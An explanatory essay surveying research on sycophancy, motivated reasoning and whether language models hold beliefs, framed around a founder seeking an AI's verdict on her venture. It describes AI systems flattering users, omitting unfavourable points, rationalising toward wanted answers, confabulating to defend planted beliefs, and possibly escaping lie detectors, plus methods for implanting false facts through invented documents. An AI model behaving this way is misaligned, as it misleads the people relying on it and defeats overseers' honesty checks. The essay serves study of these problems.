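Here h is any hypothesis, and the average covers everyone who consults the AI. As a group, they get no closer to the truth. But if the AI keeps drawing examples from the idea a founder first named, she will become more and more certain of it. This happens even if she doesn't want her idea to be right, as long as she assumes that the examples come from the world.

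The researchers tested this on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. They tend to guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the real rule. The groups differed in how it chose the sequences:

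| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, where the AI had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule.

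Someone who suspects the rule is "up by two" and sees 8, 10, 12 has an example that fits the real rule but is no closer to finding it. The chatbot with no instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences helped most. About 70% of the people who saw them still never found the rule, but their confidence fell sharply as they realized how little they knew.

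The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The gap in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant, and more people in the random group left before giving a final rating. The puzzle was also abstract and had low stakes. The founder could still have the same problem if she asked for examples of businesses like hers and received a list of real successes.

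Batista and Griffiths don't know why the ordinary chatbot behaved as it did. One possibility they suggest is that the model treats a person's stated hypothesis as a request for help verifying it. If so, an AI could shade its answers because it was trying to follow instructions rather than to flatter.

### Beliefs that training has bent

Training can give the AI a false belief before the founder has said anything. Suppose that 30% of ventures like hers succeed, but the AI learned mainly from stories of successful founders, and raters then rewarded it for optimism. It now believes that 50% succeed, and tells her so. It would tell her anxious brother the same. It is giving its own best estimate, unlike an evaluation simulator, which reports what an evaluator would conclude.

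To discover the mistake, someone would have to track the ventures the AI gave a 50% chance of success and notice that only 30% succeeded. Asking the AI whether it was sincere would not reveal the mistake, because the estimate it gave matches its private one.

It is unclear how often training changes a model's beliefs and how often it changes only what the model says. Shi and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that models can represent the right answer internally while giving a false one. In those cases, training may not have changed the belief. But that work used statements researchers already knew to be true or false, and a model probably has a weaker grasp of the truth about the founder's prospects.

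### Beliefs that follow the user's

The founder's opinion might also change what the AI believes. Suppose the AI puts her chance of success at 20% before she says she is convinced the venture will work. If all founders who succeed are this convinced, and so are 80% of those who fail, her conviction should raise the AI's estimate only to 24%. But if the AI treats her as an expert who is ten times as likely to endorse a venture that will succeed as one that will fail, its estimate rises to 71%. When it tells her 71%, it is reporting what it really believes, but it believes this because it gave her conviction too much weight.

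Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy about facts is partly this kind of overreaction. They gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions that the models normally answered correctly, and added a claim that one of the wrong answers was right. The models sometimes followed the claim when the user made it, but did so far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source. If sycophancy were mainly an attempt to please the user, the models should have sided with the user instead.

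The researchers also varied whether they told the models that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they said that only accuracy would count. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. This suggests that the models weren't agreeing with the user while privately believing something else. But training could have made agreement a habit that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

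Making a model ignore the user's mistakes can also make it ignore good corrections. In a test that included questions the models had first got wrong, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 78% of the time, and 98% of the time when the suggestion came from a credible source. Opus 5's rates were only 21% and 27%. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. An AI that had learned to discount a founder's enthusiasm might also discount her accountant's warning.

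These results may not carry over to her question, which is partly a matter of judgement. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism makes models overpraise a user's work or validate her opinions too readily. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained a program to recognise from a model's internal activity when the model was giving in to a user about a fact, then tested the program on opinions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.91 for one small model, Gemma 3, but only 0.61 for another, Llama 3.1. The two kinds of giving in therefore look alike inside Gemma 3 but quite different inside Llama 3.1.

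A model's beliefs might also drift during a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern in Gemma 3's internal activity that distinguished true answers from false ones. They then had the model process a scripted conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the pattern had reversed for questions about the conversation's subject, so that false answers looked true, but it stayed roughly the same for basic science. The researchers suggest that the model may have been playing a role, in which case its beliefs may not have changed. Still, after months of hopeful conversations, the founder's AI might similarly come to treat her success as a fact while still answering chemistry questions accurately.

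### Reasoning towards a wanted answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them rationalise. The founder's AI could settle on "yes" as soon as it reads her message, then write a page of reasons for saying so. If the reasons convince it, its answer will be sincere.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of this in three small open models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. If the hint made a model switch to the hinted option, they labelled its reasoning as motivated. They set aside cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. They then trained probes, programs that make predictions from a model's internal activity, to distinguish motivated answers from those the model would have given without the hint.

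A probe that examined the model before it had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read all of the reasoning afterwards. A probe that examined the model at the end did better. In one model, a probe identified the option the hint favoured 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, hardly more often than chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. So the hint still seems to have been influencing the model when it answered, even though its reasoning never mentioned the hint.

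The models switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, where it is harder to make a wrong answer look reasonable. The most effective hint was an answer the researchers had inserted as if the model had already given it. If the founder's AI opens by saying that her plan is excellent, it may therefore spend the rest of its reply defending that opening. But none of the hints expressed what a user hoped to hear, and a model can have good reason to defer to an expert even if it doesn't say so. The probes also can't show whether a model knows it is rationalising.

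In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) gave reasoning models a false belief about what the user had asked for. The models usually kept to it even after seeing the real request, and sometimes made up a story in which the user had been confused. Ou compares this to confabulation in people, who can sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour. He cites a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred it. Ou's result shows that a model can defend a false belief without recognising where it came from, but because he planted the beliefs deliberately, it doesn't show how often models acquire them in ordinary use.

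Reasoning can also make a model's advice more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. They favoured it more after reasoning, and generally more still when they reasoned for longer. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that people, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

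The written reasons only partly explain this. When another model tried to predict the recommendation from them, it was right about 97% of the time for honest recommendations but only 53% of the time for deceptive ones, which is about as good as guessing. Deceptive recommendations were also much easier to reverse by rewording the question or asking again. The researchers think honest answers are more stable and that models tend to settle on them as they reason.

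This is evidence against the idea that models reason mainly to justify a convenient answer. But each dilemma offered one honest option and one deceptive option, and an AI that believes its own shaded answers doesn't see itself as choosing between honesty and deception. The founder's AI could recommend honesty in every dilemma and still convince itself to endorse her plan.

### How much does this resemble human self-deception?

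The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that natural selection favours some self-deception, because people who don't know they are deceiving others are less likely to give themselves away. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memories for support, and accept the conclusion only if they can build a case that seems reasonable. Kunda's argument fits the difference between common-sense questions and algebra in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment.

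Something like the process Trivers described could happen in training. Suppose developers reward pleasing answers but penalise any that a lie detector flags. Training would then favour pleasing answers that the detector misses, including those the AI believes. Training meant to stop an AI from lying could therefore lead it to shade its answers and believe them, though this is only a conjecture.

An AI also differs from a self-deceived person in other ways. People who deceive themselves usually get something out of it, such as comfort or an advantage over others, whereas the AI may gain nothing when the founder invests. The hope that influences its reasoning is the founder's, or was once a rater's. We also tend to think that a self-deceived person half knows the truth, but an AI that simply learned the wrong success rate has no hidden knowledge of the right one. And an AI can answer in a new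 conversation without knowing what the founder hopes for, while people can't forget what they want.

### Why a lie test passes a sincere shader

A test that compares an AI's statements with its beliefs will miss an AI that believes its own shaded answers. Researchers can catch more shading by first recording what the AI says when nobody has told it which answer they want. In a test of this kind described in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), researchers ask a model a science question and record the answer as its "true belief". If the model later agrees with a user who prefers a different answer, they count the agreement as deceptive.

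| What the founder's AI does | Does it contradict its current beliefs? | Would its answer change if it didn't know her hopes? |
|---|---|---|
| Lies to please her | Yes | Yes |
| Gives only the true points in her favour | No | Yes, if her hopes guided the selection |
| States a belief that training has bent | No | No |
| Adopts her view | No | Yes |
| Reasons its way to the answer she wants | No | Yes |

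The neutral question can't show whether an AI lied or changed its mind. If the founder had persuaded the AI with a good argument, we would wrongly count it as deceptive.

Few tests check for misleading selection. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks related to deception and found that all tested for made-up content, but only 18% tested for omissions. Three touched on true but misleading statements, and none focused on them. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) exclude honest mistakes and count an omission as deceptive only if there is evidence that the AI tried to give a false impression. These rules make sense for identifying liars, but they would not classify an AI that sincerely told the founder to invest as deceptive.

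### Is one-sided advice honest?

If being honest means saying what one believes without trying to mislead, then whether an AI that shades its answers is honest depends on what it was trying to do. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) includes a definition by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues, under which a speaker withholds information if he believes a claim is false, wants the listener to believe it, and doesn't tell her it is false. An AI that believes 67% and leaves out two points so that the founder will believe 89% is doing much the same thing. It is being dishonest, even though everything it says is true.

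An AI that never thought of those two points is not dishonest in this sense, but it is like a doctor who believes her diagnosis but ordered only the tests that could confirm it. Her patient wouldn't call her a liar but would still have reason to complain. An adviser who gives a verdict implies that she has considered both sides. If the AI looked only for reasons to support the founder's plan but tells her it weighed the plan carefully, that statement is false even if the AI believes it. If the founder had asked only for the best case for investing, a one-sided answer would be honest.

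The founder can counter both kinds of one-sidedness, but each calls for a different question. If the AI knows all five points, she can ask it for a probability, and it will have to say 67% or lie. If it has thought of only three, it will sincerely answer 89%. In that case she would do better to ask for the strongest reasons against her plan, since the AI might then find the two points it missed and lower its estimate to 67%.

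## What would it take for a language model to have beliefs?

An AI can be sincere only if it has beliefs, and Byrnes was careful not to assume that it does. If the founder's AI has no beliefs, it can't lie to her about her venture or be honest with her, but its answer could still mislead her.

Friedl and colleagues answer the question with a definition, representing an AI's beliefs as a causal model, a map of what affects what in its environment. They cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt that lends this some support. Roughly, the closer an agent comes to responding perfectly to every change in its environment, the closer its causal model comes to the true one. But no assistant responds perfectly to every change, and the theorem covers only agents whose decisions affect nothing except their own reward, whereas an assistant's advice to a founder affects what she does with her savings. The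 theorem therefore leaves open whether the assistant believes anything about her venture, and philosophers disagree about what would settle the question.

### Three theories of belief

To decide whether the AI believes that the venture will probably fail, representationalists would look for an internal state that stands for this claim and plays the right role in what the AI does. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, in which the state must be able to be true or false, have effects, and mostly work as people ordinarily expect beliefs to work. For example, if the AI wants to protect the founder's savings, the state should lead it to advise against investing. Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds a different theory, estimated in 2011 that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism.

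Dispositionalists decide whether an AI believes something by looking for a stable pattern in what it says and does. An AI that believed the venture would fail would say so when asked, suggest that the founder keep her job, and treat strong early sales as a surprise. If it tells her that the venture will probably fail but then drafts a household budget that depends on its success, it has only part of the pattern. Robert Stalnaker, a leading dispositionalist, defines belief and desire together. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true, so an AI with no desires would have no beliefs.

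Schwitzgebel's own theory adds thoughts and conscious experiences to the pattern. A person who believes that a venture will fail tends both to say she is surprised and to feel surprised when it thrives. Schwitzgebel treats anything with only part of the pattern as a borderline case. If an AI spoke and reasoned like a believer but felt nothing, there would be no plain yes or no answer to whether it believed something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that feeling belongs in the definition. They argue that if aliens made contact, we could know that they had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

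Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has those beliefs and is rational. Dennett wrote that any such system "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To avoid granting beliefs to thermometers, he also required that treating the system as a believer explain it better than treating it as a physical object or a piece of equipment. Nobody can predict a chatbot's advice by working through billions of weights, so a chatbot passes that test more easily than a thermometer does. But we might predict what the founder's AI will tell her just as well from the rule "it agrees with the user" as from any belief it might have about her business.

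### The case that AIs have beliefs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that almost all of these theories allow beliefs in language agents, which are programs that give a language model a written memory and have it make plans. In a 2023 experiment, researchers placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there and worked their replies into its plans. Its conversations would be hard to explain without crediting it with that goal. Its memory consisted of English sentences that could be true or false and that shaped its actions, so it also seems to meet Fodor's conditions.

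An assistant that keeps notes about its users is partway to being a language agent. If it writes "her venture is very promising" about a founder and then relies on that note whenever she asks for help, the flattery would count as a belief under the argument from Smallville. That conclusion seems premature, because the language model still has to interpret the note, and without the note the same model might put her chances at 20%.

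Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model has internal states that represent the world. Their main example is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could work out from the model's internal activity which squares were black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the program might only have learned to reconstruct the board from traces of the moves, so researchers also alter such internal states directly and check whether the model's next move changes to suit the altered board. If it does, the model itself is using the state to keep track of the game.

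To have beliefs, a language model must do more than keep track of a game board. Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a bolder claim in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that advanced language models have the full range of beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from everyday observations instead of a theory of mind or the details of the software. They argue that ChatGPT answers questions, that answering a question implies knowing something, and that knowing something implies believing it. A sceptic could reply that we also say a calculator "answers" without crediting it with beliefs, but Cappelen and Dever maintain that ChatGPT literally answers questions. Their argument is least helpful in the founder's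 case. We may be inclined to infer that an AI knows the capital of France when it names it correctly, but when it tells her that her venture will succeed, we can't assume it believes this, because that is what we are trying to find out.

### Does predicting text require a view about what is true?

Sceptics point to these models' training. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what comes next in a text, whether a scientist or a crank wrote it. Later training rewards answers that people like. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences.

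Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with the way a model achieves it. Natural selection favoured people for leaving descendants rather than for being right, but people came to track the truth about many things because it helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model predicting the next sentence of a physics textbook would benefit from learning some physics.

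The reply shows that a model could keep track of the truth, but sceptics ask for more than that. A model that knows how often new businesses fail can use that knowledge to write an accurate report or to imitate a salesman who gets the figures wrong. The model's knowledge matters to the founder only if it guides what the model tells her.

A related objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a state is a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so it might seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn within a conversation. If the founder pastes in accounts that show heavy losses, the AI can use them for the rest of the chat. But to behave like a believer, it also has to respond to evidence, such as new sales figures, and not to a firmer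 tone.

Another objection is that a model trained only on text may not have beliefs about the world, because it has never met a customer or seen a shop close. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a causal chain still connects the model to real customers and closures, since these led people to write the text. People form beliefs about ancient Rome through similar chains. Many newer models also process images, which weakens the objection further.

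### Playing a part

In a more troubling argument about what a chatbot's statements express, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. They imagine it playing twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. The chatbot says it has thought of something and answers each question. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot was only acting as if it had one object in mind from the start, as a person would.

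The founder could run a similar check by generating the AI's verdict ten times. If it is 60% confident that her venture will succeed, it should say something like "probably" every time. If it predicts success in six replies and failure in the other four, she can't learn what it believes from any one of them, and it may have no belief about the venture.

A model can settle some things in advance, even if it doesn't do so in Shanahan's example of twenty questions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites a study in which Claude had to write a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it". An internal state associated with "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

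Goldstein and Levinstein think the instability of models' answers may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or there might be one agent with a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, that says different things to different people. If the second reply is right, the changing answers are a sign of lying, so the AI has beliefs and Byrnes is wrong to expect it to believe its own flattery.

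These suggestions lead to different predictions. Suppose the AI assures the founder that her venture will succeed, and she then asks it to plan her household budget for the next two years. If it believes what it said, it should count on income from the venture. If it is hiding a doubt to please her, it might include a large emergency fund she didn't ask for. But an AI that flattered her consistently would count on the income too, and interpretationists would then have trouble telling it from one that believed what it said.

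### Is it bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that is indifferent to truth. Lying is different, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "bullshit" describes what chatbots produce better than the popular word "hallucination", which suggests that a system that normally perceives the world has briefly misperceived it. They think a chatbot produces true and false statements in the same way, by generating text that sounds right.

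In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, in which speakers also try to mislead people about their agenda. They are confident that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether ChatGPT has intentions, which is more controversial.

If they are right, an AI can say something false without lying or being sincerely mistaken. The founder's AI might praise her plan while neither believing nor disbelieving the praise. Ordering it to tell the truth would then change only its style, because it would have no concern for truth. Interpretability might not help either, because the AI may have no hidden opinion of her plan to find.

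Those who think language models can have beliefs can reply in two ways. First, people who bullshit have beliefs but don't consult them when they speak, so an AI that bullshits could have beliefs too. Second, modern training does reward truth to some extent. Raters in Sharma and colleagues' study favoured truthful answers as well as agreeable ones, and developers now reward many answers only if a program verifies them. An AI trained this way may have internal states that track the truth and guide its answers about arithmetic or code. The charge of bullshit is more convincing on questions like the founder's, because nobody could reward the AI for getting them right. The same AI could therefore have beliefs about her spreadsheet and still bullshit about her prospects.

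### What researchers should look for inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein aim to make the search for beliefs more exact. An economist can offer people money for accurate forecasts and infer what they believe from the bets they accept. A language model can't spend the money and may not want it, but researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for an internal representation of truth, a way in which the model marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses those marks to decide what to write. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

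Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer. One reason to credit a model with beliefs is that they would help explain why it performs so well, and false beliefs would rarely do that. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions. They would have to leave out the founder's question and claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples. On settled questions, truth also tends to coincide with other things, such as what most Westerners believe or what is easy to verify online, so a researcher who thinks she has found a marker of truth may have found a marker of popular opinion.

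Coherence means that the marks should fit together. If the model treats "Paris is in France" as true, it should treat "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim without changing its meaning shouldn't change its mark. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. For instance, the founder's AI shouldn't give her venture a better chance of lasting five years than of lasting one. But records of other people's views can also be coherent. If the founder's views are consistent, an internal record of what she believes would pass this test, and so would an evaluation simulator's record of what a grader would conclude.

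Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. This is partly for researchers' convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that marked truth about cities in one way and truth about plants in another would still have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. But researchers could not then use a method developed on geography to find out what the model believes about the founder's prospects. The early evidence was somewhat discouraging, since one study found that a model could mark truth differently even between plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein expect that better methods may find regularities that simple ones miss.

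Finally, the model must use its internal marks of true and false. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then altering its internal state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state was probably working as a belief. For more complicated tasks, researchers don't understand enough about how the model chooses its words to predict how its answer should change. A model that uses its beliefs may also still be dishonest, since a deceptive adviser needs accurate beliefs as much as a candid one does.

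Uniformity matters a great deal for questions that are hard to check. Accuracy connects the model's marks to the truth, but researchers can test it only where people already know the truth. Coherence and use apply to every question, but a model could meet both standards with a record of what the founder wants to hear. Researchers can apply what they learned from settled questions to the founder's only if the model marks truth the same way on every subject.

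All four requirements concern internal representations, so an interpretationist could reject uniformity in particular and still hold that the model has beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) study outputs instead. They present the same case to the model in many different ways and ask whether a single number, representing its degree of belief, can predict its answers and decisions.

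### Whose belief would it be?

Suppose the founder tells her AI that she is convinced the venture will work, and it agrees. In a separate conversation, her anxious brother gives the same AI the same facts and says the venture will ruin her, and it agrees with him too. Whether the AI contradicted itself depends on what we mean by "the AI".

The speaker could be the trained network that serves both users. If so, it has made two incompatible claims, and it was insincere with at least one user unless it holds both beliefs at once. But David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, rejects the idea that we talk to the network itself. Beckmann and Butlin report his objections that the network is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation as the thing we talk to does, and that it behaves too differently in different settings for one description to fit. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman,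 writing as interpretationists, agree that no single set of beliefs and desires would predict everything the network does.

The hardware doesn't seem a good candidate for having the beliefs either. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many people's conversations at once.

Many philosophers therefore attribute beliefs to something closer to the single conversation. Goldstein and Lederman attribute them to the network as it runs in one conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. On this view, the founder and her brother spoke to two different believers. Each could have formed its own view from what it was told and reported that view faithfully, so both answers may have been sincere.

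Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to hold a belief. A model computes each new word separately, and he thinks little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin respond that the model also retrieves internal information it computed for earlier words. After about a hundred words, Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, retrieves this information through 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers, to compute the next word. A doubt that the model never wrote down could in principle persist in this way.

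Companies sometimes switch models mid-conversation, for instance to pass a difficult question to a more capable one. Chalmers would say that the founder is still talking to the same thing, which he calls a thread, because the new model takes over the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think that a new mind has replaced the old one. The new model reads the transcript and builds its own internal states, so it would inherit the sentence "your plan is excellent" but not necessarily any doubts the old model had. It could then sincerely believe that the plan is excellent, even if the old model had said so only to please her.

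Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether the character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant, might hold beliefs. They use "persona" for a stable character that researchers can recognise across conversations. In one of their two proposals, a mind might be one persona within one conversation, so a drastic change of character would create a new mind. But people usually say that a man whose personality changes after a brain injury is still the same man, and the new persona would have access to everything the old one had stored. In any case, an assistant that becomes more flattering has probably not changed persona. Beckmann and Butlin find evidence for only three personas, which they regard as partial: the assistant, an "evil" character and one that claims to be conscious.

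Alternatively, one persona might be a single mind across all conversations. The helpful assistant that encouraged the founder would be the same one that agreed with her brother. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case, in which two users give one persona credible but conflicting information about recent events. They suggest thinking of the mind as having branches, each with different experiences. Conflicting beliefs in different branches would then be no stranger than a person holding different beliefs at different times.

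That defence works less well for the founder's AI. She and her brother gave it the same facts and differed only in their hopes and fears, which are poor evidence about how a business will do. If the AI formed opposite beliefs in the two conversations, it did so for bad reasons, even if it was sincere in both.

| Who holds the belief | What happened when the AI agreed with both the founder and her brother |
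|---|---|
| The trained network | It contradicted itself, and was insincere at least once unless it held both beliefs |
| The network in a single conversation | Two believers disagreed, and both may have been sincere |
| A persona within a single conversation | The same, unless the persona changed partway through |
| A persona across all conversations | One believer had conflicting beliefs in separate branches |

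Whether each conversation has its own believer also affects tests for lying that compare an AI's advice with its reply to a neutral question. If so, the neutral reply is only another adviser's opinion and can't prove that the first adviser lied.

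## Do tests show that language models have beliefs, and does honesty depend on it?

Interpretationists say that a system has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does, which researchers can test. If the founder's AI believes that her venture has a 25% chance of success, that one figure should explain its answers whether she asks for a forecast, a bet or a decision.

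### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ran this kind of test on nine language models in three settings. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher on average. Each setting had 500 cases, and the models answered 16 questions about each case.

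Three of the questions asked how likely something was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four choices, each in three equivalent versions. In the first version of one choice, the researchers told the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. In the second, they offered it a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. In the third, they told it that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A model that puts the chance of disease at 25% should answer yes all three times. If the threshold rises to 33%, the bet gains only two points, and missing a sick patient is only twice as bad, it should answer no all three times.

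The researchers assumed that the model has one hidden number, z, for each case. The probability it states should fall near z, and it should be more likely to say yes when z is higher:

log-odds of a yes = a + b × (log-odds of z), with b above zero

Each question has its own a and b, which stay the same for every case. They determine how high z must be before the model switches to yes, and how sharp the switch is. Without a restriction like this, any set of answers would pass the test, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode them all. The researchers fitted the formula to some cases, then tested it on new ones. They estimated z from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or did the reverse.

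For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also treated equivalent choices differently, and often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency, and the formula predicted their answers even in a setting that had not been used to fit it. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

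In the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together. So if the founder asks a strong model for a probability, she learns a good deal about what will guide its other answers, at least when the model doesn't know what she hopes to hear.

The probability a model gives can also change as it reasons. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without giving a probability, then asked for one five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers on a case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning. The founder's AI might therefore say 20% in one conversation and 40% in the next without trying to flatter her in either.

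### What consistent answers leave open

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They claim only that "belief" is a useful description of how strong models behave, and warn that whatever plays this role in a model may work differently from human belief. Their tests also cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and an evaluation simulator could pass them too.

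None of the 16 questions came from a user who wanted a particular answer, so the study shows that strong models are consistent without that pressure, which is not the founder's situation. Researchers could repeat it with a user who says she is hoping for a yes. If the model adopted her view, a single higher probability would still predict all its answers. If it only told her what she wanted to hear, its stated probability might rise while its bets stayed the same. The researchers would then need a second number, for how much she wanted a yes, to predict its answers.

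### Looking for truth inside a model

Other researchers look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. They show the model statements they know to be true or false, and train a probe on that activity to tell the true ones from the false ones. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported some success with this method. Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to find a signal for truth without telling the probe which statements were true.

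Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in 2023 that such probes may not generalise, and that a probe can succeed by tracking something that only correlates with truth. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found an example in 2024. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixed a general truth signal with a second signal that tracks truth differently in affirmative and negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two signals.

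Newer studies have found other problems with probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in a chat. In an experiment described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers inserted replies that gave no answer, so none could be a lie, but probes could still detect which instructions the model had received. A supposed lie detector can therefore score well by detecting an instruction to lie, which the founder's AI has not been given.

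### How deeply can a model hold a false fact?

Researchers can try to give a model a new belief and see how far it spreads, instead of searching for beliefs it already has. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the fact in a persuasive prompt, editing the weights associated with it, and training the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted.

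The researchers then tested whether the model would use the fact without being asked about it. For the cake example, they had it write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another AI argue against the fact over four turns.

Prompting and document training both led the model to use false facts in related tasks, while editing the weights worked poorly. When challenged, the model often abandoned a prompted fact but usually defended one it had learned from documents, sometimes trying to persuade the AI arguing with it. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference. The model sometimes recalled that the usual advice is 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

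False facts that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether the model believed the law depends on which of these answers counts, so a single question can mislead.

The founder's enthusiasm reaches the AI through the prompt, while any general optimism about new businesses comes from its training. If the experiment's results carry over to her case, telling the AI to question its assumptions could remove the effect of her enthusiasm, but the optimism might remain. However, the prompts in the experiment stated detailed false facts rather than hopes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen prompted facts by training a model to treat them as real.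 This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the facts still did not hold up well against repeated objections.

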